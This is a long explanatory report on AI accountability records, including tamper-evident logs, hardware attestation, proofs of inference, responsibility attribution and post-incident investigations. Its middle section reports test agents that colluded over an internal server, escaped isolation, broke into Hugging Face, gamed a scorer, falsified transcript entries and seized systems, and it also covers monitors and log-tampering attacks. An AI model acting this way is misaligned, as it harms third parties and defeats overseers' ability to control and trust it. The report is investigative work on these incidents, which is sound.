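Abak grades each record at one of three levels. At the Core level, the record has the right format and its hashes agree, which a forger could easily arrange. At the Authenticated level, the signature also matches a key that the reviewer has independent reason to accept as the bank's. At the Witnessed level, an independent party has signed the log's latest hash, its length and the time, so the bank can't later remove entries from the end of the log without detection.

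The treatment of revoked keys could cause trouble in a real dispute. Suppose the bank's key leaked in July and the reviewer now treats it as revoked. The March record then drops to the Core level, because the bank's own date can't prove that it signed the record before the leak. An outside timestamp could prove this, but the record would still stay at the Core level.

Abak tested correctness, not speed. All 54 commands in the release test succeeded, though the designer was testing their own software. An outside developer's checking program matched the expected results in 17 of 18 cases, but this was not a blind test because the test package included the expected results. Another outsider wrote a program for an earlier version of AIREP and found that its signature rules could be read in more than one way, so a record that a bank had signed honestly could have failed the check.

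### What protection costs and what it catches

In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a small Python library that links log entries in a hash chain. Recording 10,000 events on one processor core took 22 microseconds (millionths of a second) per event, compared with 0.24 microseconds for adding an entry to an unprotected list. Checking a log of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. Nakrani also edited, reordered, deleted or inserted events in 2,000 trials, and the library detected every change.

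That result is weaker than it sounds because the trials did not include an attacker who recomputes all the later hashes, an attack Nakrani acknowledges the library cannot detect. Deleting the last entry of a plain hash chain also leaves a shorter chain that looks valid, so presumably the trials never deleted the last entry, or the library compared the log with a stored length.

Bindschaedler and colleagues did test the end of the log. They tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions, including the last two, and added one layer of protection at a time. The table shows the number of positions, out of ten, where the software detected each change.

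| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Plus Merkle tree | Plus published root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Delete an event | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reorder events | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Show a different log to another party | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The hash chain did not detect changes to the last event because no later hash depended on it. Only the published root revealed a second version of the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues published their roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. For a log of 100,000 events with one root per hundred events, they project fees of $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. A bank and a regulator could use a timestamping service instead if they both trust it.

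The full recorder had a median delay of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for the plain log. It therefore added about 28 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the paper describes the full 48 microseconds as added delay. A bank that made 100,000 decisions a year with ten events each would store about half a gigabyte a year, or more if its events were longer than the synthetic ones in the tests. The only real data tested were 38 events from five runs of a coding agent.

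A well-organised record also saves the reviewer time. In a staged attack, a text search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the structured fields returned only that match. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote both the attack and the searches. A mature commercial logging tool would probably have done better than their plain log.

Records held only in memory disappear if the computer loses power. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much waiting for the disk to store each record slows a system. The paper's prototype checks a request against a fixed rule and returns a signed receipt that shows whether the record was safely on disk. With four parallel workers on an Apple M4 Pro processor, waiting for the disk raised the median delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut throughput from about 27,000 requests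 a second to about 240.

Even 240 a second is more than 20 million a day, and a language model usually takes far longer than 16 milliseconds to assess a loan file. A bank therefore has little reason to choose the faster setting. Whoever holds the receipt can also use it later to demand the matching record.

Beshane tested the prototype on a single computer, using half-written records, damaged files, gaps in the numbering and signatures made with an attacker's key. It replaced an earlier prototype that had failed to reproduce its published performance figures and contained a zero-knowledge component unrelated to the decisions. Beshane, Nakrani, and Bindschaedler and colleagues each tested only their own software, and none tested it in a working bank or against an outside attacker.

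### Adding human approvals

The refusal also depended on earlier choices by people, such as the decision to use the model for loans. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, January 2026) proposed a log that combines these choices with technical events. Software adds an entry when staff train, test, deploy or reconfigure a model. Staff add approvals, waivers of normal controls, and formal statements, for example that testing was complete. Each staff entry includes the person responsible, the reasons and any limits. Shared identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment let a reviewer put both kinds of entry on one timeline.

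They illustrate this with a bank chatbot that recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The log would show which instructions were active that day and who had approved the chatbot's release, but investigators would still have to interview staff to learn why it gave that advice. In the loan case, a reviewer might reach a serious finding without examining the model, if such a log showed that the risk committee had approved it only for loans below 10,000 and the applicant had asked for 15,000.

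Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that the idea is practical. It protects the log only with a hash chain, so whoever controls the file can rewrite it. They also acknowledge that the log shows the order of events but not whether one caused another.

### Dividing responsibility between several agents

Software from several companies may contribute to one refusal. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a system for working out how responsible each participant was. Every participant signs its messages, and in each one it cites the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. After something goes wrong, the system discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome. It then reruns the event with some of the remaining messages changed, to find which changes would have prevented the harm.

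The degree of responsibility is

1 / (number of messages changed + number of other messages held fixed)

for the smallest combination that prevents the outcome. Suppose a credit-checking agent and a fraud-checking agent each send a message that is enough for a refusal. Changing either message alone makes no difference, but changing both prevents the refusal, so each agent gets a responsibility of 1/2. The numbers aren't shares of blame and need not add up to one.

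In Du and Chen's system, a participant counts as culpable only if it was a cause and its own signed conduct broke a duty registered in advance. They prove that a participant that kept to its duties can never be found culpable, even if all the others conspire, use valid keys and alter the record. The theorem follows almost directly from this definition. The system's guarantees also rest on three demanding assumptions: every component can be rerun exactly, all influence passes through recorded messages, and nobody steals a signing key.

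Another theorem shows that a culprit who deletes signed messages after the log is sealed can create doubt but cannot obtain a clean acquittal. The system reports the gap, identifies who wrote the missing messages and widens the range of possible responsibility.

In simulations, forged messages made the system blame an innocent participant in all 450 trials on an unsigned copy of the log, but had no effect on the signed copy. In 600 simulated conspiracies, insiders with valid keys always made an innocent participant a real cause of the harm, but the system never found that participant culpable.

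Du and Chen also ran teams of language models on school mathematics problems and scored how well different methods assigned responsibility for failures. Their system had an average error of 0.16, compared with 0.59 for a language model asked to name the agent responsible. The system had an advantage because the correct answers in this test came from the same definition of responsibility that it uses. On an outside benchmark of 184 logs that nobody can rerun, a reduced version of the system named the right agent 41% of the time, and language models did so 41% to 51% of the time. A bank that rents its model is closer to the situation in this second test.

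The finding on culpability depends on the registered duties as much as on the evidence. When Du and Chen changed the duties but kept the facts the same, the finding reversed in about 70% of cases. A bank and its provider would therefore need to agree on their duties before any dispute.

### An attestation from start to finish

None of these records proves that the named weights produced the refusal. Trusted hardware could show this if the provider had designed its service as follows.

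1. The provider publishes the hashes of its serving software and of the approved weights.
2. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software it loads into the isolated area. That software then hashes the weights as it loads them.
3. The software creates a new pair of signing keys and keeps the private key inside the isolated area.
4. The bank sends a fresh random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old attestation.
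5. The chip uses its built-in key to sign the random number, the two hashes and the new public key.
6. The bank checks this signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the manufacturer has not revoked it, and compares the hashes with the published ones.
7. The bank sends the loan application. The software runs the model and uses its new key to sign the hashes of the request and the reply.

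If the bank keeps the attestation and the signed reply, the reviewer can repeat the checks in September. The main benefit, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, is that the evidence comes from the chip and not from the company that operates it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* applies the same principle to privacy, so that only servers that can be verified as trustworthy can read the data.

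Trusted hardware adds modest overhead compared with a zero-knowledge proof. The chip runs the model as ordinary code, and the extra work is mainly encrypting data that enters or leaves the isolated area and signing each reply.

Researchers have published physical attacks that defeat some trusted hardware, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that attestation on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This limitation matters in the loan case because the provider whose honesty is in question may also physically control the server.

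### Proofs of inference in 2026

The largest model with a full zero-knowledge proof in recent work is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic described FlashProve, the system that produced the proof, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026). In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts the system's overhead at 70 to 95 times compared with running the model alone.

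*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a competing system and compares the two. The table compares both with zkLLM, an older system, using measurements from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run | 0.18 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB |
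| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 220 seconds for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB per request |

FlashProve and Sable each used a single GPU. Checking a proof took 2.36 seconds for zkLLM and 19 seconds for Sable, which needs only one ordinary processor core for the check. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) found that checking times across published systems ranged from milliseconds to seconds.

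Zero-knowledge proof systems have improved quickly. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) credits zkLLM as the first system to produce proofs for a model with 13 billion weights, and reports that zkPyTorch took 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion. *zkComposer* (2026) measured zkGPT, a system for small models, and found that it took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that the model had generated in under a tenth of a second, a slowdown of about 1,560 times, compared with 41 to 50 times for Sable. The models and hardware differ, so these numbers show only the general trend. Developers' own timings can be hard to reproduce. When *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reran a public version of zkLLM on a different graphics card, it took about 1.9 times as long as originally reported.

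The two 2026 systems, FlashProve and Sable, prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the highest-scoring one after the given text. This would be enough if the bank's model answered with the single token "refuse" at temperature zero. For a long answer, an optional check covers every token but applies a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply still passes if someone cuts it short. Sable proves the whole reply, including the random draws and the point at which the model stopped.

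Unlike FlashProve, however, Sable doesn't hide the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. The provider in the loan case would need something like FlashProve.

Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because a proof requires an exactly defined calculation. This changes some of the output. On encyclopaedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of Maverick differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token of an answer independently had a 6.8% chance of differing, a 100-token answer would match the original in full less than one time in a thousand.

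A provider that served the ordinary model in March therefore can't usually prove that reply in September. It would have to serve the whole-number version from the start. The loss of quality may be small, since Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics. But small changes matter most for borderline applications, and the bank would have to test the version it used.

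If the provider did serve the whole-number version, it could in principle wait for a complaint before producing a proof, as long as it had kept the prompt, seed and weights. Solberg puts the cost of a proof at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, so even proving all of a bank's 100,000 decisions a year would cost about $6,400 with a model of that size.

Some methods need less computation because they check only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of a model's layers and has been run on a model as large as Llama-2-70B, though only once. Even a small sample should catch a provider that swapped in a different model, because every layer would change. If the provider altered only one of 80 layers, a random check of eight would miss it 90% of the time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* spot-checks paths through the network,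 and its checks take about 12 milliseconds, but it also gives a weaker guarantee than a full proof.

### Published hashes, recorded tests and escrow

A 2026 proposal would have AI companies combine several of these tools when they release a model. Its starting point is that two customers who use "Model 4.5" on different days may be using different models, a problem that also affects the loan dispute.

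The provider would first publish a hash of each deployed version as part of the model's name and run the model so that others can reproduce its outputs exactly. The bank's log would then identify the exact version used, and any update by an honest provider would change the name. A dishonest provider could still publish one hash and run other weights, so the bank would need an attestation or a proof to rule that out. The hash should also cover the provider's filters and serving software, because these can change an answer even when the weights stay the same.

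The company would also run its safety tests inside trusted hardware and keep the complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation. Outsiders could then confirm that the company tested the model it released and published the whole transcript, which they currently can't do with published safety reports. But a company could still run the tests ten times and publish only the best run, so it would have to register each run before starting it.

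Finally, the company would place a copy of the model in escrow, where someone would hold it for later release under agreed conditions. One suggested condition is that public models have overtaken it on every risk the company tracks. After release, anyone could compare the copy with the published hash and rerun the recorded tests. Escrow would preserve the March version even if the provider retired it and deleted its weights. But the release might come years too late for the applicant, so a reviewer would need supervised access to the copy before then. The bank would also have to keep its own prompt and documents, because the escrow would hold only the model.

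The proposal suggests using zero-knowledge proofs before release to show that the hidden model produced particular outputs. FlashProve makes this more realistic than it was a year earlier, at least for a company willing to serve a whole-number version of its model.

### False inputs, missing events and bad decisions

None of these tools can detect a false input, and Abak explicitly says that AIREP cannot establish real-world truth. If the credit agency had confused the applicant with someone of the same name, the reviewer would need outside evidence, such as the applicant's bank statements, to find the error.

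The prototypes also cannot show that they recorded every action. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder, because an action that bypasses it leaves no entry. They suggest using trusted hardware to run the software through which the agent acts, which would make a bypass harder but not impossible. Du and Chen measured the effect of missing messages by moving 31% of the communication between agents outside the recorded channel. On their scale, where a sole cause has a responsibility of 1, an average responsibility of 0.157 became invisible. The system did not shift that responsibility onto anyone else, but some of those who had contributed to the harm looked less responsible than they were.

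To find out whether the refusal was justified, the reviewer would have to assess the loan application again. The model and the loan officer might have done everything the bank required and still have refused someone who would have repaid. Du and Chen prove that when people or software can follow every rule and still make mistakes, no test based only on recorded conduct can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch every wrong output that caused harm.

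## Investigations that relied on logs and transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why. They used ordinary transcripts, a copy of the agents' messages to each other, and interviews with staff. They had no signed records like those in the prototypes.

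In 2025, Ezell and colleagues listed what investigators need. Activity logs should cover every input and output of the model and its surrounding software, including reasoning text and times. Documentation should show how the developer trained and changed each version. Investigators also need to know what each tool allowed the agent to do and what state the tool was in before and after the agent used it. In serious cases, they should be able to rerun the incident on the same model version. They may then be able to tell whether the cause was a fault in the system, such as bad training feedback, a problem in its surroundings, such as an impossible task, or a mistake by the agent, such as overlooking an instruction.

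### How two companies' records identified the attacker

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent must use the flaw to retrieve a secret text called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. Some found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. They also used the server to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

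OpenAI's August technical report shows that its staff had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

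Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Three days later, OpenAI began investigating an alert about unusual activity on its own systems, not yet knowing that the two events were connected. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and the name of OpenAI's server appeared in its own investigation. The companies identified the attacker by comparing records, since each had only part of the evidence.

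### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited two outside groups to study the agents' behaviour: METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work. Two METR employees and one from Redwood made three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI to run AI models that helped them read the material. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

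The visits were necessary because the first records were badly incomplete. OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, then 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To see what was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the agents responsible for only three of these. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

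For the third visit, OpenAI searched instead for every agent that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators sampled another 100 messages. They traced 93 of them to the exact actions that produced them, and six more to an agent but not to a specific action. METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained just over 90% of it. Given the sample size, the true share of messages traceable to an exact action could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

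This method works because the messages and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. Transcripts alone could not have shown how many others were missing. However, the sample would not include an agent that took part in the attack without posting on the main board. Some agents communicated elsewhere, including through outside services, although METR's searches suggested that this was a small minority of the traffic.

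The fuller dataset also let the investigators correct mistakes. They learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in messages, was the name of an agent, one of the main organisers. They had earlier taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects.

### Sequence, stated reasons and cooperation

On the evening of 8 July, one agent with an impossible task posted a request for help on what became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day, agents began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including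 all the main coordinators that METR had identified. The investigators never learned why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

About 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

The agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, even though they could already produce every flag. Their reasoning text indicates that they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. They seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

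The investigators had an AI model label the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not check these labels in detail.

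OpenAI's report instead emphasizes that agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that can already produce the flags. The reports also differ on how many working Hugging Face credentials an agent found on 10 July. METR counts two, while OpenAI counts 14, and readers cannot tell which number is right without the transcripts. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the agreed scope.

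Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another concluded that the activity was malicious and did not take part. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

The evidence of cooperation is stronger than the evidence of motive, because it consists of messages that one agent sent and others acted on. Agents assigned work to each other, reserved shared resources and vetoed each other's plans. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help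 the others.

On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began using digital signatures to prove who had written a message. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published public keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### What was missing from the record

The table compares the evidence that Ezell and colleagues recommend with what the investigators had.

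| Recommended evidence | What METR had |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text, actions and results | About 1,300 transcripts, most with a small part missing |
| Time of each action | Approximate start and end times of each transcript only |
| State of the tools | A copy of the message board made on 20 July, and other data on request |
| Training history and changes | Outside the agreed scope |
| The same model, for reruns | No access to the main model |

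Without a time for each action, the investigators could not directly establish the order of events across agents. They looked for moments when an agent had checked a clock or received a dated reply, and estimated the times in between. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. The test overrepresented stretches with many known times, so errors elsewhere may be larger. One event seemed to predate the message board, which METR attributes to a wrong time, a misordered transcript or a wrong label.

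The investigators' lack of access to the model was a more serious problem. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI stated that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not run counterfactual tests, such as telling an agent that nobody would read its transcript and seeing whether it still joined the attack. They could report only the reasons the agents wrote down, which may not have been the real ones.

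OpenAI ran its own experiments after the incident. Using the instructions and software from its commercial products could reduce models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task by a factor of more than 100, which suggests that the test setup contributed a great deal to the incident. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and METR's investigation did not cover them.

Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reported the same day that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Either those logs differ from the ones METR received, or OpenAI had not observed the changes METR found. Signed records would help only if the agents had no access to the signing process.

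The copy of the message board had a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained extensive control over the system that hosted the board. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had deleted or edited messages, because it saw several try and none succeed. However, its transcripts did not cover that last day.

### AI tools that read the logs

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million, the whole set would contain roughly a billion words, which would take a person more than seven years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

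METR acknowledges that one analysis agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and that nobody noticed for some time. Another agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked samples by hand, but often had to trust summaries they could not verify.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

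GPT-5.6 Sol analysed an attack in which it had taken part, as the model behind about 5% of the agents. METR found no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Using another company's model for part of the analysis would have reduced this concern. The findings on motive depend most on the analysis agents' judgement, while counts, such as the number of messages, depend on it least because anyone with the data could recount them.

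Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the evidence of the break-in with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the evidence contained attack code. According to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, the team instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights that it could run itself. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops systems for controlled data sharing, proposes that investigators send proof of who they are and where the logs came from, so that a provider can make an exception. METR's investigators ran into the same safeguards at first, but OpenAI could switch them off.

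An automated search can also miss a whole incident. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, and in September the company added a fourth. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's AI search had covered 141,000 transcripts and missed this case. Anthropic then extended the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. How reassuring this is depends on how often the wider search misses incidents, which its size does not show. Anthropic could estimate that rate by inserting a few dozen known incidents into the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

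Companies are also starting to use AI to read transcripts while agents are still running. OpenAI has described a monitor that follows an agent's whole run instead of judging each action separately, and can pause the session and alert the user. After the July incident, the company extended its monitoring of reasoning text to research systems. It believes its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but only OpenAI has the data to test it.

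### Who set the terms

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, which concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, cooperation, and whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded several questions that a regulator would probably ask:

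- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- how far the break-in had reached
- whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were adequate

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations to protect its intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

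Critics objected that three people were far too few and that the scope left out the most alarming events, including the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems. They also objected to using GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate a group of agents that had included the same model. Some disputed the report's independence because OpenAI could edit it and could decline to invite the investigators back. One critic called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, which would require legal powers to compel a company to cooperate.

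METR's own assessment is much more favorable. METR praises OpenAI for bringing in outsiders while the company was still investigating, answering questions openly, and providing more data when the first sets proved inadequate. It calls the exercise an excellent precedent. But METR also discloses that it knew it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and editing. It stands by its substantive conclusions.

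The critics are right that this was not an independent inquiry into the whole incident, but there are good reasons to take its findings on the seven agreed questions seriously. The investigators discovered that their first dataset was inadequate, told OpenAI, and got a much better one. They also published findings that were uncomfortable for OpenAI, including the falsified entries. The main difficulty is that nobody outside METR and OpenAI can check METR's assurance about the redactions.

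Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report also omits the specific prompt it gave the agents. The system prompt and the user's instructions are among the first items on Ezell and colleagues' list, and other researchers would need them to attempt anything similar with another model. Forlini found Hugging Face's account of the attack more technical than OpenAI's, with lines of code and evidence from its systems.

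### Three months of missing audit entries

An ordinary failure can leave a log incomplete even if nobody alters it. OpenAI keeps an audit log for business customers that records administrative changes to their accounts, such as who created an API key or added a user. It does not contain prompts or replies. From November 2025 to February 2026, many entries never reached the log.

OpenAI traced the missing audit entries to a reorganisation of its software. In November, engineers split one large service into several smaller ones and failed to set a configuration value that one of them needed to publish audit entries. That service otherwise worked normally, but its audit entries were lost. An unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring that might have caught the errors, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of entries. It learned of the problem from customers. Engineers opened an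 incident at 16:47 Pacific time on 19 February and had released a fix by 19:04.

The loss affected 18 types of event, including the creation and deletion of API keys and changes to users, projects and rate limits, which control spending or usage. OpenAI could reconstruct part of the history from its databases, which still showed, for example, that a key existed, but not who had created it. OpenAI had recorded the user, session and internet address behind each change only in the audit log, so it had no other copy when the entries were lost. For six types of update, it could recover only the latest change to each item. Its cloud supplier, Microsoft's Azure, had no detailed history of the databases either.

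Suppose someone at the bank created an API key in January 2026 and the loan software used it in March. The restored entry will show the reviewer that the key exists but not who created it, which leaves a gap in the evidence about who is answerable.

The log was incomplete rather than altered. A signed hash chain would have passed every check, because the missing entries had never been added. OpenAI wrote the reconstructed entries in February about events that may have happened in December. They can be accurate, but a log should mark them as reconstructions because they were not made at the time.

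A customer could have noticed the gap by comparing the audit log with its own records. If the bank's change-management system recorded a new key on 12 January and OpenAI's log had no entry for it, the bank would have known something was wrong more than a month before OpenAI did. OpenAI now recommends that affected customers use their own records as a second source. It has also added alerts for unexpected drops in each type of entry, and is starting to keep a second copy of the details of who made each change.

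Planned deletion can also leave gaps in the record. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years when it detected a policy violation. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI can arrange for the companies to keep none of this data.

### What outsiders could check in other cases

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of its four incidents. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. An outsider could check some of the actions against the records of the organisations the models broke into, if those organisations agreed. It is harder to check whether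 the models had good reason to believe they were in a simulation, because that depends on everything they had seen, including the instructions and each system's replies.

Anthropic has also agreed to an investigation by METR, on broader terms than OpenAI's. The initial period is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. METR may also examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so investigators can check whether the behaviour was part of a pattern, which they could not do at OpenAI.

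Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August from its own tests. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Because the institute ran the tests, it had its own account of the incident and could report it without waiting for Anthropic to disclose it.

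The most independent investigation started with a public website. In September 2026, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Someone had since deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The day after the report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

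The researchers did not need OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI could not limit their questions or edit their findings. Anyone can repeat their work while the wiki's edit history remains online. But that history contains only what the agents posted. An investigator would still need OpenAI's transcripts to find out what instructions the agents had, which model they ran on and what reasoning preceded each post.

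## How courts have used AI records in disputes

Most records of AI decisions are on company servers, and outsiders usually need the company's consent to see them. A court can order the company to produce the records, but this helps only if the company can find them. A judge may still have to decide whether they are reliable enough to put before a jury.

### The Tesla crash data

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22 and standing by the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

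The car's computer packed its crash data into a single file, which Tesla calls a snapshot. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the file immediately and that Tesla's servers automatically confirmed receiving it. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes a dispute over crash data in lawsuits against Tesla, which Benavides Leon's family sued in 2021 and Angulo sued in 2022. From May 2023, the plaintiffs requested the data and a video that Tesla could make from it. Tesla found footage from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It had searched for two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip, and found neither. Tesla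 concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot, and in May 2024 it told the court that it had no more log data to produce.

The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers, and the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to check its contents. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected because this could start a software update and overwrite the evidence. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for the hacker to extract the data. Working from an exact copy of the unit's memory, the hacker found within minutes key crash data that the car had marked for deletion. The copy also contained the confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later acknowledged that the file had been on its servers all along.

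The evidence had already been at risk in 2019, when a police investigator took both of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. The investigator testified that a technician there said the data was corrupted. The technician stated that he never switched on the Autopilot unit, but Tesla later withdrew that account because it found evidence that the unit transmitted data during the visit.

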